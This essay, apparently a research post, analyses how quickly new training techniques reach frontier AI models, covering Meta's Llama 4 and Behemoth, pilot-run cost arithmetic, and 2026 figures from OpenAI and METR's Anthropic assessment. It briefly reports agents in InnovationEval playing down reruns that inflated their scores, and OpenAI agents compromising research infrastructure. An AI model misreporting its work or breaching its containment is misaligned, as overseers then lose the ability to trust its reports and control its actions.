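Staying dense probably used a lot of extra compute. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of public information, lists 2.38 million chip-hours for Maverick's pretraining. The largest Llama 3 model needed about 26 million at the speed Meta reports. Even so, Maverick scored higher on four of the five text tests that Meta ran on both models before post-training:

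| Test | Llama 3, 405 billion (dense) | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.6 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 53.5 | 61.2 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 74.4 | 77.6 |
| Questions in several languages (TyDiQA) | 34.3 | 31.7 |

The mixture-of-experts design explains only part of Maverick's improvement. Maverick also had newer and more varied data, and it learned partly from the outputs of Behemoth, a much larger model whose own training is not counted in the 2.38 million hours.

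### Many changes at once

Meta released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, on 5 April 2025, while Behemoth was still in training. Besides adopting mixture-of-experts, Meta had trained Behemoth with eight-bit numbers, introduced a new rule for carrying settings between model sizes, and mixed images with text from the start of pretraining. It had also more than doubled the training data and reorganised post-training.

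In *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, Siegler quotes a CNBC report that the sudden success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 led Meta to reconsider Llama's design. Some staff wanted to keep Llama 4 dense, but executives hoped that a mixture-of-experts design would help them overtake OpenAI. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Meta may already have been working on mixture-of-experts models. If Meta chose this design only after R1 appeared, it had less than eleven weeks before the release. Pretraining Scout and Maverick would have taken almost three of those weeks on 16,384 chips, leaving little time for large pilot runs.

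Independent tests gave mixed results. The testing company Artificial Analysis rated the models among the best of those that answer without a long reasoning stage, but Interconnects' *Llama 4* describes other results as ranging from medium to bad. Although Meta advertised Scout as handling 10 million tokens, *Llama does not look good 4 anything* reports exceptionally poor results on one test of long texts, even at 60,000 tokens.

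Meta also damaged its credibility. A version of Maverick reached second place on the voting site LMArena, but Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* notes that this was not the version Meta had released. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have been clearer, according to FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad*. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the benchmark results "were fudged a little bit".

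In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth and that staff doubted it was good enough to release (Reuters, *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports*, 2025). Meta postponed the release from April to June, and then to autumn or later. It eventually abandoned the model because it performed poorly, according to Glenn K. Lockwood's *Llama 4*.

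### What went wrong with Behemoth?

Meta has not published a full explanation. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, suggest four causes: the form of attention, the routing of tokens to experts, the quality of the data and poor coordination. Their account is the opinion of outside analysts, though it has more technical detail than others.

Patel and colleagues report that Behemoth used chunked attention, which divides a text into fixed blocks. In most layers, a token can use only the earlier tokens in its own block, so the first token of a block has no context there. A few layers still cover the whole text. Patel and colleagues think chunked attention made long chains of reasoning harder, and that Meta lacked the tests to detect the problem.

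The routing problem is more subtle. Usually each token goes to the experts that score highest for it, which can overload the popular ones. In expert-choice routing, each expert instead takes a fixed number of tokens:

tokens per expert = experts per token × tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts

With 131,072 tokens, 16 experts and one expert per token, each expert takes its 8,192 highest-scoring tokens, so all the experts process the same number of tokens. But whether an expert takes a token can depend on later tokens in the same text, which don't exist yet when the model is writing an answer. Patel and colleagues report that Meta switched to the usual method partway through the run, and that the model ended up worse than if Meta had used that method throughout.

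Dwarkesh's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* mentions the same explanation for Llama 4 only as a rumour, and Dwarkesh says he doesn't understand why such a small mismatch would do so much harm. No published experiment changes one part of Llama 4 at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each part hurt the model. Mixture-of-experts in general is unlikely to be the cause, since DeepSeek and Moonshot trained successful models with it and Maverick did well for its compute.

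### When is the risk worth taking?

Suppose that a run with the old design costs 100 units. A new technique would save 10 of them, but a failure would add 50 units of wasted training and repairs. If p is the chance of failure:

expected cost with the technique = 90 + 50p

This is below 100 if p is below 10 ÷ 50, or 20 per cent. If failure also delays the model and raises the total loss to 200, the limit falls to 10 ÷ 200, or 5 per cent. A technique with a 10 per cent chance of failing is worth adopting in the first case but not in the second.

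A 2-unit pilot run can change that decision. In the table, the pilot reveals every fault, and the developer returns to the old design if one appears.

| Chance of failure | Loss from failure | Keep the old design | Adopt without a pilot | Run a pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 100 | 91 | 92.2 |
| 10% | 50 | 100 | 95 | 93 |
| 10% | 200 | 100 | 110 | 93 |

In the last row, a developer without a pilot would keep the old design, at a cost of 100 units. Running a pilot lowers the expected cost by 7 units to 93, including the cost of the pilot itself. In the first row, the technique is safe enough to adopt without a pilot, so running one adds 1.2 units to the expected cost.

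Real pilots miss some faults, and the pilot in the last row is worth running only if it catches at least 63 per cent of them. For a run of Llama 3's size, a 2-unit pilot would run for about 32 hours on the full cluster and use 76 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs Meta used to choose the model's size. It could expose a badly unbalanced router, but it could easily miss a fault that takes weeks to appear.

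If mixture-of-experts had halved the cost of Llama 3, adopting it would have been worthwhile at any failure risk below 25 per cent, even with a loss of 200. On cost alone, Meta's decision not to adopt it makes sense only if the company expected a smaller saving, a much larger loss or a high chance of failure. It would have been reasonable for a team that was already moving to a new cluster and scaling up 50-fold to expect a high chance of failure.

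The Behemoth case suggests that lateness can cost far more than wasted compute. Training Behemoth on 30 trillion tokens would take about 37 million chip-hours, or $74 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Meta then went a year without releasing another major language model. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta also invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, mainly to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and his best staff. One failed run doesn't explain the whole investment, but Kan and colleagues say that Llama 4's release prompted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to rebuild the AI organisation.

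### Caution, habit and blame

A cautious team can name the problem it fears and the test result that would change its mind. If no result would change the decision, the team is probably acting out of habit. In 2024, Meta said it feared instability, but it did not publish an estimate of the risk or of the saving it gave up.

LeCun thinks Meta's product teams were too timid. In an interview quoted by Futurism, he said they rejected many new ideas from researchers and chose what was "essentially safe and proved". However, he had little to do with Llama after the first version and regards language models as a dead end on the way to superintelligence. The product teams may have had good reasons to turn down some of the researchers' ideas.

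Unclear responsibility can cause delay or haste. Patel and colleagues describe competing research directions at Meta and a lack of leadership to choose between them. Some design choices went into Llama 4 without proper tests. At another company, the same confusion might have delayed a good technique for months because nobody had the authority to approve it.

Managers' personal incentives usually favour delay. A manager who approves a technique that ruins a run may lose their job, but hardly anyone notices when the company misses a saving. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and "sidelined the entire GenAI organization". Managers who expect such treatment will be more cautious than is best for the company.

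Existing systems are sometimes a good reason to wait. CNBC, as quoted by Siegler, reported that outside developers generally found dense models easier to fine-tune and build into their apps, and that Meta had planned to base better voice features on a dense Llama 4. When deciding whether to switch, a company should count the cost of redoing that work but not the money already spent on the old system, though the people who built it may find that hard to accept. Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026), in *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, accuse middle managers there of spending resources on overcomplicated systems and losing sight of what the wider company needs.

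### Would automated researchers make new techniques safer?

Automated researchers could lower the chance of failure by running checks that people skip. For example, an agent could change the last token of a text and see whether the model's calculations for earlier tokens change. This test takes seconds and would expose expert-choice routing's dependence on later tokens. Agents could also write the long-text tests that Meta reportedly lacked, or test a new data-cleaning system before a run depends on it.

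Automated researchers could also reduce the loss from a failure. If agents watching a run noticed a fault early enough to cut the loss from 50 units to 25, the acceptable chance of failure would double to 40 per cent. They could also keep the old design ready to run, so that switching back to it takes days instead of months. Llama 3's automatic systems already did something similar for broken hardware, but a chip that stops working is much easier to detect than a model that is learning slightly less than it should.

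Automated researchers may produce more changes than anyone can check. Dwarkesh's notes record a conversation with someone who stressed the need for discipline when combining compute multipliers, because each can introduce a small bug that biases training. This person also expected new kinds of faults to keep appearing as runs get larger.

If each change independently has a 2 per cent chance of hiding a serious fault, a run with 5 changes has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one fault, and a run with 20 changes has about a 33 per cent chance. To bring that back to 10 per cent, the agents would have to reduce the risk of each change to about 0.5 per cent. Changes can also interfere with one another, and going from 5 changes to 20 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 190.

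Agents' own reports are not enough to show that the risk has fallen, since the agents in InnovationEval left out or played down the reruns that inflated their scores. A developer could have separate agents check the code, but would still need to limit how many untested combinations of changes enter an expensive run. I expect automation to make a single, well-tested change safer, but the whole run may not be safer if the developer then allows many more changes.

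The decision took 4 of the 52 weeks in the hypothetical technique's lag. Agents could probably prepare the evidence in a few days, and a short pilot would add a few more. That would shorten the decision to about a week in total, if someone had the authority to make it.

### Meta's scaling ladder

Meta began rebuilding its AI development in the summer of 2025 and released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* calls the model the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which the company has to confirm that its methods work on each generation of models before it trains a larger one. Meta says it can now reach Maverick's level of ability with less than a tenth of the compute.

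Several updates followed, including Muse Spark 1.1 in July and 1.3 in September. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which uses a larger base model, and described it as the next step on the ladder (Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026)). Muse Spark therefore served as a very large pilot that Meta could also offer to users, which made the pilot cheaper. But Muse Wonder came out six months after Muse Spark, and a technique that needs testing at each size may have to wait that long between steps.

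### The price of waiting

Competition makes keeping an old design more expensive. Suppose that keeping it costs a developer 20 units in lost customers, on top of the 10 it could have saved by switching. If a failed run would cost 200, the highest acceptable risk of failure rises from 5 per cent to 15 per cent (30 ÷ 200). But a failed run also does more harm when rivals are releasing models quickly. If it would cost 600, the limit falls back to 5 per cent.

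Rivals' results also provide evidence. When DeepSeek published a successful mixture-of-experts model, other developers could lower their estimates of the risk without paying for a pilot. If an estimate fell from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, the technique would become worth adopting even with a loss of 200. This evidence applies best to the design the rival used, so Meta could learn little from DeepSeek's success about chunked attention or switching routing methods halfway through a run.

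Developers lose this benefit when their rivals stop publishing. Meta described the Llama 3 run in detail, down to the number of failed power supplies. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta has not disclosed Muse Spark's architecture or number of parameters, so outsiders don't know whether it is a mixture-of-experts model.

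## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: how much faster has development become?

The leading companies now publish little about individual techniques, but in September 2026 OpenAI published figures on how AI had changed its research. In November METR published an assessment of how AI had changed research at Anthropic, which had given METR's staff access to internal records. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Neither account covers how long a technique takes to reach a frontier model, so outsiders have to infer what happened to the adoption lag.

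### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI describes much of AI research as labour-intensive work aimed at getting an improvement into a core model. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations to judge the model, and build the infrastructure to test the change at scale. During training they catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and they integrate successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay all the others.

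By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. If an agent-hour were worth as much as a human hour, the research workforce would have roughly quadrupled. But the 3.1 figure measures running time, so an hour spent on a hopeless approach counts as much as an hour spent fixing a serious bug.

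OpenAI also sorted the agents' work using Epoch AI's inventory of research tasks. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the work.

The best sign of a shorter delay is a fall in requests for help. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also declined in a main channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers who once waited hours for a colleague's answer may now get one from an agent in minutes, which would shorten integration engineering.

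In August, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. However, OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments even without better tools.

Agents succeeded more often in July than in January on both easy and hard tasks, but people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A researcher who starts such a task in the evening may find the next morning that the agent went wrong in its first hour. OpenAI calls its current system an automated research intern, meaning it can do well-defined work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

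### A two-week pause

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service (software that runs programs in isolation) that it used for training. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Until 6 August, most of the reinforcement learning compute for models in the GPT-6 Astra class went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures.

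On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and confined it to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

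This delay doesn't fit neatly into any of the six. The agents' behaviour held up any technique waiting for one of those runs, even if it had passed every test. Institutional risk aversion comes closest, though OpenAI feared the model rather than the technique. The effect on adoption probably depended on which model a technique needed. Researchers could still test new methods on older models, and had more chips to do so, but anything that required Astra had to wait.

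Such pauses also matter more as research gets faster. A two-week pause is 4 per cent of a 52-week lag but 7 per cent of a 29-week one.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not test Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

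The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that models Anthropic never released were placed on the same timeline as the public ones by the date when most employees could use them.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
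|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including private evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, so it achieved nearly as much in one year as it previously had in two. The interval in the first row is too narrow because it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for which models were included or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

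METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic had also improved relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. If part of the acceleration came from catching up with rivals, it is weaker evidence of how much AI can speed up research.

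The cause of the acceleration is even harder to establish. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. It tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration under way in October 2026. By that estimate, if progress had exactly doubled, it would have been 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Other causes probably contributed heavily in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no agreed view of AI's share.

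Another researcher's account is directly relevant to reimplementation. According to Brinsa, people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and with AI they tried far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life".

In a document published in August, Anthropic also said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

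*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team read its expectations into ambiguous data.

### What Anthropic kept private

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of the models, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would show how quickly new compute multipliers were reaching Anthropic's models, so they are probably the closest thing to a record of its adoption lags.

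*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, as Mowshowitz points out, so readers can't tell whether the company has chips in reserve, expects a large delivery, or has learned to answer questions with fewer experiments. The difference matters to other developers, because a company with a fixed supply of chips could adopt more efficient experiments but couldn't get more chips.

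METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so even a reader with full access might not reach the same conclusion. I would treat "about twice as fast" as the informed opinion of a careful team that saw more than anyone else outside Anthropic, and the 80 per cent figure as closer to a guess.

### How much faster do researchers feel?

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains in their own work. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a median estimate of twofold for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an average of about fourfold for Claude Mythos Preview that spring. By October, staff put the gain from their most capable internal model at about 12-fold. This last figure comes from emoji reactions to informal Slack polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

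People may also mean different things by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test. AI makes technical staff four times as productive if Anthropic would value it the same as having every technical employee, without AI, work four times as fast at everything from meetings to coding. The essay's guess is that, by this test, Mythos makes them only about 1.55 times as productive.

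Other surveys show how much the wording matters. The median respondent to a survey that METR (2026) published in May reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

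Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code offers another way to estimate the speedup. It would mean eight times as much research if each project still needed as much code as before, but less if easier coding has led people to write more code per project. Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, applies several standard economic models of this trade-off, and the gain from coding agents is more than twofold in all of them. The models assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which Anthropic itself doubts, and some of Kwa's colleagues reject the conclusion.

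METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured speed-up in an experiment instead of relying on people's impressions. It randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed, as Anthropic's staff estimated, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast as without AI. This was a pilot on one task, and making a script faster suits AI unusually well. The result still gives some reason to think that 12-fold is too high for research as a whole, unless the newest internal models are far better than Fable 5.

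### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a gain of about tenfold is plausible. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra starts from doubled progress and works backwards in three steps.

The first step separates research from computing power. A model's capabilities depend on its effective compute:

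effective compute = compute multipliers × training compute

When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose that training compute and multipliers each used to supply half of the growth, so the total was 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate and total growth doubles to 2, multipliers have to supply 1.5, three times as much as before. If multipliers had supplied two-thirds of the original growth, they would need to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

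The second step asks how much labour it takes to find multipliers that quickly. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and Cotra uses a simple Cobb–Douglas model in which the two matter equally:

rate of finding multipliers ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

In the third step, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes the easy improvements twice as fast also reaches the difficult ones sooner. It then needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace, more than it can get by hiring. Cotra estimates, with wide uncertainty, that the necessary gain is about tenfold after several months of faster progress.

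A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher does ten days of thinking, reading and coding in one day. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring more people, no matter how many.

Cotra notes that the result is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because small changes in the starting figure change the result a lot. The table applies the first two steps to several of METR's numbers, assuming that multipliers and training compute previously contributed equally.

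| Overall progress | Rate of finding multipliers | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

The third step would raise all four answers. METR would not have been surprised by either the first row or the last, so its data fit a threefold labour gain almost as well as a tenfold one.

### Can labour replace compute?

Cotra's second step assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of compute. Economists describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

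research effort = (a × labour^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

Labour and compute both start at 1, and a is the weight on labour. ρ sets how easily one can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). More labour can raise research effort without limit when σ is above 1, but only up to a limit when σ is below 1, because labour cannot replace some experiments. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas.

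The table keeps compute fixed and gives labour and compute equal weight.

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 | None |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The third row applies Amdahl's law to a project that is half labour. Whitfill and Wu's two models give estimates on opposite sides of 1, one similar to the top row and the other similar to the bottom row.

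Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's acceleration rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. Labour grew faster while compute stayed on its earlier trend, yet progress roughly doubled. Progress could not have doubled if σ were 0.1. Even at 0.5, multipliers could arrive at most twice as fast, while doubled progress seems to require 2.5 to 3 times. Giving labour a larger weight would raise that limit, so the argument is strongest against the most extreme claims.

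Davidson still thinks compute could become a limit later. One doubling of labour is too small to test this, because the top three rows of the table differ by less than 15 per cent with twice the labour but fifteenfold with 100 times the labour. Some algorithms may also emerge only at larger scales of training, in which case researchers could run out of improvements to find until they had more chips. Davidson acknowledges that METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks counts against this, but the finding covers only the next year.

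Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions whether compute really stayed on its old path. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, whereas Tadepalli is concerned with the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a version of the Cobb–Douglas model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

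software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Progress triples if labour and experiment compute both triple, or if labour alone rises 7.4-fold. So a company that increased its chips in proportion to its labour could have doubled its overall progress with much less than ten times the labour. Tadepalli also uses the exponents to divide the credit between the two inputs. If METR's 80 per cent is the joint effect of AI labour and extra experiment compute, AI labour accounts for 0.55 × 80, or 44, percentage points of it.

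This argument depends on how easily Anthropic could find the chips. It had to buy them or divert them from training and paying customers, and each further batch would probably cost it more than the last. How to divide the credit between chips and AI is also partly a matter of definition. Without agents to write the extra experiments, the extra chips might have sat mostly idle, so one could reasonably credit their effect to AI.

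The disagreement depends on how fast Anthropic's experiment compute grew in 2026, which Anthropic knows and outsiders don't. If it grew about as fast as in 2024, Davidson's reading is right and labour has replaced compute surprisingly well. If it grew several times faster, the acceleration shows mostly that labour and compute work well together. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments while greatly increasing its chips, which fits Tadepalli's account a little better, but this is evidence about a different company.

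### From faster progress to a shorter lag

None of these figures measures the adoption lag, and progress can double without any technique arriving sooner. Little's law, a rule from the study of queues, connects the two when the flow is steady:

techniques in progress = techniques adopted per year × average lag in years

Suppose a company is working on 20 techniques at a time and each takes a year to reach its models, so it adopts 20 a year. It could adopt 40 a year either by halving the lag to six months or by keeping the lag at a year and working on 40 techniques at once. Its models would improve at the same rate in both cases.

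Both companies are probably working on more techniques at once and also moving each one along faster. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments and people at Anthropic tried "far more ideas", which suggests that more techniques are in progress. Agents now handle help requests and save a day or two of coding on each idea, which suggests that each technique gets through the early stages sooner. If Anthropic now adopts techniques at three times the rate and has twice as many in progress, its average lag has fallen by a third, which would take a 52-week lag to about 35 weeks. The doubling is an invented figure, and a different guess would give a very different lag.

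AECI counts only models that Anthropic had trained far enough for its employees to use, so large tests and the schedule of training runs can't have held total progress to its old rate. Large tests and the wait for a training run might still delay each technique by as many weeks as in 2024, if each run now includes more changes. Some of the faster progress could also have come from a few techniques with unusually large multipliers, in which case the number of techniques adopted might hardly have changed.

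Companies could settle this with their own records. For every technique in a core training run, they would need to know when someone first proposed or read about it, when they first had a working version, when a test first succeeded, and when the run started. Comparing the runs of 2024 with those of 2026 would show which of the intervals between these steps had shrunk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such dates.
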